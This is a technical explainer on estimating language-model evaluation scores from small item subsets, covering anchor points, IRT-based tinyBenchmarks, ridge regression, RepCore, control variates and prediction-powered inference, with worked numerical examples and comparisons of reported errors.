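The most informative items give a biased pass rate because they aren't typical of the suite, so another approach is to look for items that are. If past models have passed or failed a group of items together, running the whole group on a new version is mostly redundant, and one item can represent the rest. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, call such an item an anchor point.

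The groups depend on how models behave on the items, not on the items' topics. Vivek and colleagues mapped questions from six MMLU subjects by which models did well on them. High-school and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other two subjects, yet their questions often lay far apart on the map. In a safety suite, a request for malware and a request for a forged prescription might belong in the same group because the same models comply with both.

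### From past results to anchor points

1. Describe each item by a list of numbers. The simplest list is its column in the response matrix. Its fitted IRT parameters are an alternative.
2. Sort the items into $K$ clusters with k-means. This algorithm places $K$ centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
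3. In each cluster, take the item nearest the centre as the anchor.
4. Give each anchor a weight $w_k = N_k/N$, where $N_k$ is the number of items in its cluster.
5. Run the new version on the anchors and estimate its pass rate as $\sum_k w_k x_k$.

K-means results depend on where the cluster centres start. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* therefore runs k-means with 100 clusters from five random starts and keeps the best result.

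Here are five past models and ten items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Pass rate | Anchor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 80% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 30% |
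| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

With three clusters, items 1–5 form one, items 6–8 another and items 9–10 the last. The centre of the largest cluster is the average of its five columns, (1, 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0). The squared distance from this centre is 0.08 for items 1, 2 and 3, and 0.68 for items 4 and 5. Any of the first three can therefore represent the cluster, and this example uses item 1. Items 6 and 9, chosen in the same way, represent the other two clusters. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so model C, which passes items 1 and 6 but fails item 9, gets an estimate of 80%.

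The estimates miss the true pass rates by 6 points on average, because the results on items 4, 5 and 8 don't exactly match those on their anchors. A plain average of the three anchors would miss by 11 points.

### The first tests of anchor points

Vivek and colleagues worked with classification tasks and used each model's confidence in the correct label instead of a pass or fail. They measured how strongly two items' confidences correlate across models and chose the anchors that minimise

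$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j \in \text{cluster } k} \big(1 - \text{corr}(\text{anchor}_k, j)\big)$$

They tested this on six tasks from GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, with 87 combinations of model and prompt. In each of 100 runs, they used 10 random combinations to choose the anchor items, then ranked the other 77. Averaged over sets of 1 to 30 items, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 with the full ranking, against 0.53 for random items. Clustering the items by the similarity of their text gave 0.33.

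The benefit was limited to small sets. The correlation levelled off at around 100 anchors, and randomly chosen items could do better than anchors when the sets were large. Vivek and colleagues also found a small group of unusual items that the anchors represented poorly, regardless of the number of anchors or the random start.

They also tried to predict the new model's result on every item they had not run. For each of these items, they used past models' results to fit a straight line predicting confidence on the item from confidence on its anchor. With ten anchors, the predicted label matched the model's actual label on 80% of items. A much cruder method, which copied the labels of the past model that behaved most like the new one on ten random items, matched on 79%.

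For a new version, the most similar past model is almost certainly the old version. In the running example, copying the old version's results would correctly predict 92% of the items but give an estimated change of zero. High accuracy on individual items is therefore no evidence that a method can measure a difference between versions.

### Filling in unrun items with IRT

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) extended anchor points to tests without label confidences and combined them with item response theory (IRT). They clustered items either by past results or by IRT parameters. With hundreds of calibration models, each item has hundreds of past results, many of them partly due to chance. Its IRT description has at most 16 numbers, which makes the distances between items more stable.

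A fitted IRT model also predicts the results that are missing. The developer estimates the new version's ability $\hat\theta$ from the $n$ items in the compact set $C$, then adds the observed passes to the predicted chances for all the other items:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{p-IRT}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in C} x_j + \sum_{j \notin C} P_j(\hat\theta)\right)$$

Maia Polo and colleagues call this performance-IRT, or p-IRT. It averages the predicted chances over the whole suite, except that it uses actual results for the items that were run. With 100 of 6,000 items, those results are 1.7% of the values averaged, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the ability and the item parameters. If the IRT model describes the new version badly, running more items won't remove the error until the compact set covers much of the suite.

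The weighted anchors have the opposite weakness, since they make few assumptions but are noisy. Generalised p-IRT, or gp-IRT, mixes the two:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{gp-IRT}} = \lambda \sum_{j \in C} w_j x_j + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_{\text{p-IRT}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the weighted average and $b$ is the bias of p-IRT. To estimate $b$, Maia Polo and colleagues fit the IRT model to some of the calibration models, score the remaining models on half the items, and predict their pass rates on the other half. The average absolute error of these predictions is the estimate. For a random sample, $v$ is the variance of one result divided by $n$. For anchors, they divide this by 4, assuming that good anchors halve the standard error.

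Suppose a version passes about 90% of items, so the result on one item has a variance of 0.09, and the compact set has 100 anchors. Then $v = 0.09/(4 \times 100) = 0.000225$. If p-IRT is typically wrong by 2 points, $b^2 = 0.0004$ and $\lambda = 0.64$. If the anchors give 86% and p-IRT gives 89%, the combined estimate is $0.64 \times 86 + 0.36 \times 89 = 87.1\%$. With 400 anchors, $\lambda$ would rise to 0.88. The factor of 4 is an unmeasured default, so a developer who used it with poor anchors would give them too much weight.

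### The 2-point result

Maia Polo and colleagues ran their main test on 395 models from a public leaderboard that covers six benchmarks and about 29,000 items. They used three quarters of the models for calibration and the rest for testing, splitting them either at random or by date, with the newest models in the test group. They also tried HELM Lite, with 30 models, and AlpacaEval 2.0, with 100.

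With 100 items per benchmark, the best methods estimated scores with an average error of about 2 points, both for randomly chosen models and for recent ones. On MMLU, this meant running 100 questions instead of 14,000, and the estimates were within 4 points of the full score for all but one of 99 test models.

Anchors chosen from past results became clearly less accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, while those chosen from IRT parameters were only slightly affected. A version with new safety rules may likewise pass and fail items in combinations that no past model showed, so IRT parameters are the safer basis for clustering if there are enough models to fit them.

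Maia Polo and colleagues report the error for each benchmark in the notes that accompany their released 100-item sets. For MMLU, the weighted anchors alone had an average error of 2.4 points, and gp-IRT had an average error of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across models. These figures probably understate the error slightly, because the team built five sets for each benchmark from different random starts and released the one that did best on the test models.

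### Regressing the full score on the answers

It is also possible to skip clusters and abilities and learn directly how past models' full scores depended on their answers to the compact set. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, do this with ridge regression. For calibration model $m$ with full score $s_m$ and result $x_{mj}$ on item $j$, it finds the coefficients that minimise

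$$\sum_m \Big(s_m - w_0 - \sum_{j \in C} w_j x_{mj}\Big)^2 + r \sum_{j \in C} w_j^2$$

The second term penalises large coefficients. Without it, coefficients for 100 items fitted to 100 calibration models would match the past scores perfectly but predict new ones badly. The developer chooses the penalty $r$ by cross-validation, fitting the coefficients on some calibration models and checking the predictions on others.

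In the ten-item example, regression without a penalty gives

$$\hat{p} = 30 + 30x_1 + 10x_6 + 10x_9$$

in percentage points. This reproduces all five pass rates exactly, whereas the cluster weights missed by 6 points on average. But it has four coefficients for five models, so the perfect fit is weak evidence.

The coefficients are also smaller than the cluster weights of 50, 30 and 20. The constant makes up the difference, but predictions can only range from 30%, for a version that fails all ten items, to 80%, for one that passes them all. Bowyer and colleagues also found in real data that predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using such a set on models much better or worse than those used to build it. Even within the usual range, this kind of regression can make an improvement near the top look smaller than it is.

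Kernel ridge regression, a variant, can also use pairs of answers jointly. On a safety suite, refusing a harmful request and answering its harmless lookalike might together predict a high score better than the two results would separately. Bowyer and colleagues apply both regressions to sets chosen by other methods, including anchor points, and find that this usually improves the predictions. They also propose choosing items by minimum redundancy maximum relevance. This method starts with the item most closely related to the full score, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Relevance is how closely an item relates to the full score, and redundancy is its average overlap with the items already chosen.

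For a linear regression, the estimated difference between two versions is

$$\hat{D} = \sum_{j \in C} w_j\,(x_j^{\text{new}} - x_j^{\text{old}})$$

In the difference between two versions' predicted scores, the constant cancels and only items whose result changed contribute. However, the coefficients come from differences among past models, which may matter little between two versions of the same model.

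### When few past models exist

Clustering items by past results is unreliable when only a few models have been tested, and a new suite may have results from only five or ten. If all ten models pass the same half of the items, those items have identical columns, so they fall into one cluster and a single anchor carries half the total weight. This is likely on a safety suite, where most models pass most items.

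Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, replace passes and fails with the models' internal representations. A language model produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step of an answer. Their method, RepCore, works as follows:

1. Run the past models on every item and record the hidden state at the end of each answer.
2. Train a small network to compress each hidden state to 32 numbers from which it can predict whether the answer was correct. Each past model has its own input layer and shares the remaining layers, which makes the numbers comparable across models.
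3. Average the 32 numbers for each item over the past models, cluster the items and take the one nearest each centre.
4. Run the new model on these anchors. Fit a line that predicts its result on an item from the share of past models that passed it, and use the line to fill in the unrun items.

The table gives the average error in points with 30 items, over five benchmarks.

| Past models | Weighted anchor points | gp-IRT | RepCore |
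|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The weighted score remained inaccurate with more anchors. With ten past models and 100 items, its error was 11.1 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain random sample, 2.7 for gp-IRT and 2.8 for RepCore. Hidden states therefore help most when the compact set and the pool of past models are both very small, and even then they reduce the error only slightly compared with gp-IRT. The improvement in ranking was clearer, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for RepCore and 0.82 for gp-IRT when using five past models and 30 items.

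RepCore needs hidden states only from the past models, so a developer can choose the items with open models or its own and then use them to test a model behind an API. But when Zhang and colleagues used only strong past models, the error with 30 items rose from 4.9 to 9.2 points. A pool of a developer's own recent versions would also contain only strong models, so it makes sense to add weaker models and models from other families.

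RepCore's last step also limits what it can detect, because its line gives the same prediction for any two unrun items that the same share of past models passed. It would therefore spread a decline in one category over all categories, as an IRT model with a single ability would.

Other methods need no past results. *Scales++* (2025) groups items by the cognitive demands they make, and predicts scores on a public leaderboard with an average error of 3.2 points from 0.25% of its items. Ling and colleagues point out that the main risk of choosing items by content is that items that look different can test similar abilities. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) makes fuller use of past runs by converting the stored answers into embeddings and predicting a new model's score from them. It is guaranteed to beat the plain average over the same prompts only if there are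 enough past models, so it doesn't solve the shortage.

### Why an error of 2 points does not settle a difference of 2 points

tinyBenchmarks reports an average error in single scores. A developer comparing two versions needs the error in the difference between their scores, which depends on whether the errors in the two scores cancel.

For gp-IRT on MMLU, an average error of 1.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.5 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.2$ points. If the errors of two versions have an average of zero and a correlation $\rho$, the typical error in their difference is

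$$2.2 \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With no correlation this is 3.1 points, slightly worse than the 2.8 points from testing both versions in the running example on 100 random items. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.2 points, and with 0.9 it is 1.0. The correlation would have to reach about 0.9 for the 95% interval around a measured drop of 2 points to just exclude zero.

Errors cancel when an anchor misrepresents its cluster in the same way for both versions, but not when results change on only some of the cluster's items. In the ten-item example, suppose the old version passes items 1–8 and fails items 9 and 10. Its true pass rate and anchor estimate are both 80%. If the new version also fails items 4 and 5, its true pass rate falls to 60%, but its estimate stays at 80%. If it instead fails item 1 as well as items 9 and 10, its true pass rate falls only to 70%, but its estimate falls to 30%.

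Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, and scored them on the full benchmarks and on the 100-item sets from tinyBenchmarks. The table shows the ten models' average score and, in brackets, their standard deviation in points.

| Benchmark | Full set | Weighted anchors | gp-IRT |
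|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (science questions) | 39.7 (0.80) | 46.2 (1.80) | 42.3 (1.86) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1 (0.41) | 3.2 (1.16) | 4.6 (1.49) |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 70.1 (0.21) | 71.8 (2.06) | 68.8 (2.42) |

On HellaSwag, gp-IRT's estimate of the average score was off by 1.3 points, in line with its published accuracy, but it made the spread between the models more than ten times as large. Two of these models typically differ by about 0.3 points on the full set but would appear to differ by about 3.4 on the compact set. Among 70 other models, up to 12% of pairs came out in the wrong order. Madaan and colleagues accept such sets for estimating one model's score but caution against using them to compare models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) likewise found that no ten-item set correctly ordered models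 2 points apart more than 65% of the time.

### How much depends on a single anchor

Cluster weights make the estimate sensitive to individual answers. An anchor that represents 180 of 6,000 items has a weight of 3%. If its result changes from pass to fail, the estimated pass rate drops by 3 points, which is more than the difference in the running example. That drop is correct if the other 179 items also changed from pass to fail, but if only the anchor changed, the true drop is less than 0.02 points.

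Chance alone can cause such a change. If a version passes this anchor in 70% of runs, the randomness of one answer contributes a standard error of $0.03 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 1.4 points. Running the anchor five times and averaging cuts this to 0.6. New items are usually a better use of runs than repeats, but repeats make sense here because this one answer has so much weight. Using gp-IRT also reduces the effect. With $\lambda = 0.64$, one failed anchor directly lowers the estimated score by 1.9 points instead of 3, in addition to any change through the estimated ability.

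The sum of squared weights measures how uneven a set is. Suppose 20 anchors stand for 180 items each and 80 anchors stand for 30 items each, which together cover the 6,000. Then

$$\sum_k w_k^2 = 20 \times 0.03^2 + 80 \times 0.005^2 = 0.020$$

If the anchors were no more representative than random items, these 100 would be as noisy as $1/0.020 = 50$ equally weighted ones, and the standard error of the paired difference would be 4.0 points instead of 2.8. The clustering therefore has to halve the variance to match an equally weighted random sample of 100 items.

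A simple remedy is to treat the clusters as strata. The developer merges the smallest clusters and draws items at random from each one in proportion to its size, instead of taking the item nearest the centre. A cluster of 180 items then supplies three of the 100 test items, and a changed result on one of them moves the estimate by 1 point. Randomly drawn items are somewhat less representative than the central ones, but the formulas for stratified sampling give a valid standard error, which a fixed set of anchors lacks.

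## Using known scores as control variates

The average score on a random sample of items has a valid standard error, but it doesn't use past results on the items outside the sample. Predictions from past results do use them, but they can be wrong without any sign of it. A control variate combines the two methods, using a quantity that correlates with the score the developer wants to estimate and has a known average over the whole suite. Comparing that known average with the quantity's average on the sample shows whether the sample is too easy or too hard.

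Suppose the developer in the running example draws a random sample of 400 items. The old version passed 368 of them, or 92%, but it passes 90% of the full suite, so the sample is slightly too easy. The new version passes 358 of the 400, or 89.5%. This is probably higher than its score on the full suite would be, so the developer has to decide how much to subtract.

### The estimator and its best coefficient

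Let $y_i$ be the new version's result on item $i$ and $g_i$ the value of the control. Their averages over the sample are $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{g}$, and the control's average over the whole suite is $G$. The estimate is

$$\hat{p}_c = \bar{y} - c\,(\bar{g} - G)$$

Over repeated draws, $\bar{g}$ averages $G$. The correction therefore averages zero, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed coefficient $c$. The coefficient affects only the variance:

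$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_c) = \frac{1}{n}\big[\text{Var}(y) - 2c\,\text{Cov}(y,g) + c^2\,\text{Var}(g)\big]$$

This is a parabola in $c$. Its slope is zero at

$$c^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,g)}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

and putting $c^*$ back into the formula gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_{c^*}) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the control and the result across items. A control therefore removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, or equivalently saves that share of the items for the same precision. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the items and a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%. Saving half of them takes a correlation of 0.71.

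### The old version's results as the control

A developer who has run the old version on the whole suite can use its results as the control. The old version's average is exactly 90%, and its results on the 400 sampled items are already recorded. Its results have a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of 0.058 with the new version's results, so the best coefficient is 0.058/0.09 = 0.64. The correlation is 0.59, so using the control removes 35% of the variance.

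| Coefficient | Meaning | Variance per item | Standard error, 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New version alone | 0.1056 | 1.62 points |
| 0.5 | Rough guess, too low | 0.0701 | 1.32 points |
| 0.64 | Best coefficient | 0.0682 | 1.31 points |
| 0.8 | Rough guess, too high | 0.0704 | 1.33 points |
| 1 | Paired difference | 0.0796 | 1.41 points |

Pairing is a control variate with its coefficient fixed at 1, because the estimated change is then $\hat{p}_1 - G = \bar{y} - \bar{g}$, the paired difference. In the sample above, pairing lowers the estimate from 89.5% to 87.5%, which is 2.5 points below the old version's score. The best coefficient lowers it only to 88.2%, which is 1.8 points below that score.

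Pairing overcorrects because the two versions don't agree on every item. The new version passes 94.4% of the items that the old version passed and 30% of those it failed. Replacing a sampled item that the old version failed with one it passed therefore raises the new version's expected number of passes by 0.944 − 0.30 = 0.64, not by 1, so the best coefficient is 0.64.

For a pass-or-fail control, the correction is a reweighting. In the sample, the new version passed 348 of the 368 items that the old version had passed (94.6%) and 10 of the 32 it had failed (31.3%). Weighting these rates by the suite's proportions gives 0.9 × 94.6 + 0.1 × 31.3 = 88.2%. Stratifying the sample by the old version's result, with 360 items it had passed and 40 it had failed, would give the same standard error of 1.31 points.

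The improvement over pairing is modest. To get a 95% interval that just excludes zero around a drop of 2 points, the developer needs about 655 items instead of about 760. But the adjustment takes only a line of arithmetic, and the table shows that even a rough guess at the coefficient gives nearly all of the improvement.

The improvement can be larger when the versions agree less. If the best coefficient is below 0.5, pairing is noisier than comparing the new version's sample average with the old version's known score. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired difference has about the same variance per item as a single score, which puts a typical pair of models at that boundary. The correlation for such a pair is 0.5, so pairing gains nothing over using the known score, while the best coefficient cuts the variance by 25%.

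The damaged category falls on the side of the boundary where pairing increases the error. Suppose the old version passed 90% of its items, and the new one passes 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The best coefficient is then 0.4. With 33 items, the standard error is 8.2 points for the new version alone, 8.6 with pairing and 8.0 with the best coefficient. Old results predict new ones poorly in a category where much has changed, so adjusting the coefficient is no substitute for drawing more items there.

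### When the correction is valid

The argument that the correction averages zero depends on drawing the items at random. If the developer picked them for their information or their position in a cluster, $\bar{g}$ differs from $G$ by design. The correction may still remove some of the bias, but it isn't guaranteed to remove all of it. Random sampling with unequal probabilities is fine as long as the developer knows each item's probability of selection and weights the items accordingly.

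The developer must also know the control's average beyond the sample. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, show that without such extra information the plain sample average is already the best unbiased estimate. Estimating the control's average from further items is acceptable if there are many of them. According to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a control with values on $N'$ additional items removes a share

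$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N'}$$

of the variance. With 400 scored items and 400 additional ones, this is half of $\rho^2$. With the other 5,600 items of the suite it is 93%. The second figure applies when the developer wants the pass rate on similar prompts in general, because the suite is then only a sample too. When the target is the suite itself, the control's average is exact and the full $\rho^2$ applies.

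Developers usually have to estimate the coefficient from the same sample, which makes the result slightly biased because an unusual draw affects both the coefficient and the gap it multiplies. Chaganty and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 100 items to 400 cuts the bias to a quarter but the standard error only to a half, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison.

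Fitting many coefficients is riskier. By a standard formula for $q$ controls and normally distributed scores, estimating the coefficients from $n$ items multiplies the variance by $(n-2)/(n-q-2)$. With 400 items and one control, the increase is 0.3%. With the same 400 items and 100 past models as separate controls, it is 34%, so together the controls would have to explain a quarter of the variance just to offset this increase. Combining them into one prediction first, with a penalty on large coefficients, is better.

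The coefficient also can't be computed when a sample contains no item that the old version failed, which happens in about 4% of samples of 30 items. Saldías and colleagues advise caution with 30 items or fewer, though their results were no worse at that size. A developer can avoid the problem by taking the coefficient from earlier pairs of versions. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, because the coefficient doesn't depend on the new sample.

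### Predictions and cheap judges as controls

Any number available for every item can be a control. It doesn't have to be accurate on average, because a constant error appears in both $\bar{g}$ and $G$ and cancels, so a prediction that is ten points too high on every item works as well as one without that error. But predicting 88% for every item is useless, even if 88% is the correct average, because it doesn't distinguish one item from another.

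| Control | What must cover the whole suite | What the developer saves |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's results | Its stored run | Runs and scoring of the new version |
| Similar models' results | Their stored runs | Runs and scoring of the new version |
| IRT predictions | Fitted item parameters | Runs and scoring of the new version |
| Cheap judge's verdicts | The new version's answers and the cheap verdicts | Human labels or calls to an expensive judge |

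IRT predictions are an obvious choice of control variate for a developer who has already fitted item parameters. A poor fit directly biases the p-IRT estimate, whereas the control variate method uses actual results to correct the same predictions. If the new version's pass rate on the sampled items is 2 percentage points lower than IRT predicted, the correction lowers the predicted average for the whole suite by 2 points.

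But predicted chances usually explain little of the variance in individual pass/fail results. Suppose IRT correctly predicts a 98% chance of a pass on half the items and 78% on the other half. The predictions then have a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.1056 for the results, so they remove only 9% of the noise. The old version's actual results remove 35% in the running example because they also capture quirks the two versions share.

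Scores from a cheap judge are a different kind of control because the new version must first answer every item, or at least many more than the human or the expensive judge will score. This makes sense when careful scoring is the main cost, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid generating 6,000 answers.

### Prediction-powered inference and AIPW

Much recent work on this idea uses the name prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for studies with a few measurements and many machine predictions. It averages the predictions over the unmeasured items, then adds the average error of the predictions on the measured ones. With $m_j$ as the prediction for item $j$,

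$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{sample}} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (y_j - m_j)$$

This is the control variate estimate with a coefficient of $N/(N-n)$, which is 1.07 for a sample of 400 from 6,000 items. A later version, PPI++, uses the best coefficient instead, and choosing it is called "power tuning".

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is an older and more general form, which Robins and colleagues developed in 1994. It allows each item its own probability of selection $\pi_j$:

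$$\hat{p}_{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_j - m_j}{\pi_j}\right)$$

If every prediction is zero, this reduces to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If every item has the same chance of selection, $n/N$, it becomes the control variate estimate with a coefficient of 1.

AIPW is doubly robust, a property that *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes in a study of sepsis patients. The estimate is unbiased if either the selection probabilities or the predictions are correct. In hospital records, doctors chose each patient's treatment, so researchers have to model the selection probabilities and may get them wrong. A developer who draws test items at random sets these probabilities and knows them exactly. Even very poor predictions then cause no bias, which is why *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026)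 calls AIPW a safe estimator.

Bad predictions can reduce precision when the coefficient is fixed at 1. Suppose a predictor marks 90% of the items as passes, but picks them at random. Its variance of 0.09 adds to the 0.1056 of the results, and the standard error for 400 items rises from 1.62 to 2.2 points, the same as when comparing two versions on separate samples. A fitted coefficient would be close to zero here, which would bring the standard error back to about 1.62. Power tuning is therefore worth using whenever the developer isn't sure how good the predictions are.

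Some bias can return if the developer trains the predictor on the same items that later correct it. In the extreme case, the predictor memorises the sampled results. Its errors on them are then zero, so the formula makes no correction and returns the raw predictions, with an interval that is far too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Split the sampled items at random into, say, five groups.
2. Train the predictor five times, leaving out a different group each time.
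3. For each sampled item, use the prediction from the training run that left it out.
4. For the items outside the sample, average the five predictions.

Every error in the correction then comes from an item that the predictor had not seen.

### Savings in human labels

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use control variates to evaluate language systems. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and used the usual automatic metrics as controls. These metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, counted the words that a system's output shared with a reference text. They cost almost nothing but were poor substitutes for human judgment.

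The savings were small, at 7–13% of the human judgments. One reason was low correlation. For one question-answering system, ROUGE correlated with human judgment at only 0.31 across individual answers, although it ranked whole systems well. The other reason was that people disagreed with one another. If $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance between outputs in their average human rating and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of a single judgment around that average, then

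$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_{c^*}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_a^2}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the control's correlation with the average rating. No control can reduce the second term. For ratings of overall summary quality, the two variances were equal, so even a perfect metric would have saved only half the judgments. Asking people to edit the summary instead of rating it cut the relative noise by nearly two thirds. The randomness in a language model's answers limits controls in the same way, because an old result can't predict the chance part of a new one.

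In their machine translation study, Saldías and colleagues also combined the document strata with a control variate. For each translated segment, the control variate was a prediction from the 25 rated segments with the most similar scores on ten automatic metrics. The table shows the average error over samples of 5–50% of the segments.

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
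| Random sample | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Strata by document | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Control variate | 0.158 | 0.246 |
| Strata and control variate | 0.147 | 0.224 |

The two methods complement each other because a segment's document and its metric scores provide different information. When Saldías and colleagues built the strata from the metric scores instead, adding the control variate barely helped. On data from the following year, the combination cut the error by 21% for Chinese to English but by only 7% for English to German and English to Russian. The combination reduces only the number of expert ratings needed, since all the translations already existed.

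Large language models have made better controls available. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. They used GPT-4 and several reward models, which are trained to score answers by human preference, as cheap evaluators. Using GPT-4 reduced the number of human labels needed by about 12% on both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two collections of human preferences. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reduced the number by 8% on each. After training on the existing human labels, it reduced the number by 25% on Chatbot Arena and 13% on MT-Bench. The training data for each comparison excluded the model under test, so these savings should carry over to new models.

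Zhou and colleagues also tested the formula by calculating $\rho^2$ for each pair of models and reducing the number of human labels by that share. The error matched that of the full human sample almost exactly. A developer can therefore score a small pilot sample with both evaluators and calculate $\rho^2$ to decide whether the control is worth using. The same method can reduce calls to an expensive judge. When GPT-4 replaced the human raters, a reward model with 2 billion parameters reduced the number of GPT-4 verdicts needed by 23% on Chatbot Arena and 15% on MT-Bench.

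Better judges may not make these savings much larger. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the true labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when one of the best available models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing its strongest model usually doesn't have a more accurate model to use as a judge.

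A judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. If 88% of answers are safe, a judge that rates every answer safe agrees with the human labels 88% of the time but is useless as a control variate. A judge that correctly classifies 95% of the safe answers and 60% of the unsafe ones agrees 91% of the time and reduces the number of human labels needed by 31%.

### Savings in model runs

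A developer who wants to run fewer items has to get the control variate from something other than the new version's answers. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use past models' results. They run the new model on a random sample of 50 items, then fit a ridge regression that predicts its result on an item from the past models' results on that item. They put the predictions into the AIPW formula.

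Regressing past models' full scores on their answers to a compact set uses data only from the past models, so it assumes that the new model follows the same pattern. AIPW instead fits a regression to the new model's own answers to estimate which past models it resembles, then corrects the predictions using the new model's actual results. Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW beat the plain average on all 19 benchmarks when the new models resembled the past ones, and that it had a smaller advantage on stronger models.

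*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) fills in the whole response matrix at once. Its default algorithm approximates each result using a few hidden factors for the model and the item, much like an item response model with several abilities but without the logistic curve. It fills the empty cells with a first guess, fits the factors, replaces the guesses with the fitted values and repeats. The method then uses the completed values as control variates, with cross-fitting and a tuned coefficient.

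Using several factors lets the control draw on different past models for different items. For example, a new model might resemble one earlier model on mathematics and another on creative writing. Neither would be a good control for the whole suite, but the predicted scores in the completed matrix can follow the first model's scores on mathematics and the second's on creative writing. An IRT model can also supply the predictions, an option Fisch and colleagues tested for pass-or-fail results.

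The method was tested on five benchmarks covering instructions, general knowledge, sourced answers, translation and software repair. When the new models had run on a small part of the suite, the confidence intervals for their scores were on average over 20% narrower than those from a plain random sample. On average, running about 45% of the items gave the precision that normally takes 60%. The advantage was greatest when the models had run on 10–20% of the suite, and it shrank as the sample grew because fewer unrun items remained to predict. Skipping an item saved both running the model and scoring its output.

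The intervals for the difference between two new models were over 30% narrower than those from two separate random samples. Part of that gain comes from running both models on the same items, which a developer should do anyway. Adding the completed matrix to a shared sample still improved on the shared sample alone.

When Fisch and colleagues treated the filled-in cells as real results, without the correction, the error was sometimes larger than with a plain random sample, and the intervals contained the true value too rarely. With the correction, 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, whichever past models supplied the predictions. The choice of past models affected only the width of the intervals. A random selection worked best and the lowest-scoring models worked worst, though even those helped a little.

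*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses predictions to choose the items rather than to correct the average. A small model is given a few labelled examples and predicts the answers to all the items. Items on which the tested model is likely to have a high loss are more likely to be selected, and weights remove the resulting bias. On four text-classification tasks, this cut the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random sampling. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could choose items for testing one with 70 billion.

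The basic method saves only labels, because it runs the large model on every item to find where its predictions differ from the small model's. Berrada and colleagues also tried selecting items using the small model alone, so that the large one runs only on the selected items. For tests that already have answer keys, they selected items by the small model's actual loss. This gave a lower error than random selection on three of the four tasks and about the same error on the fourth.

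These results may not carry over to a safety suite. Berrada and colleagues measured a loss based on the model's probability for the correct label, which can vary much more between items than a pass-or-fail score does. Wrong labels are another danger, since mislabeled items also tend to have a high loss. In one failed case, Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 sentences with the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled.

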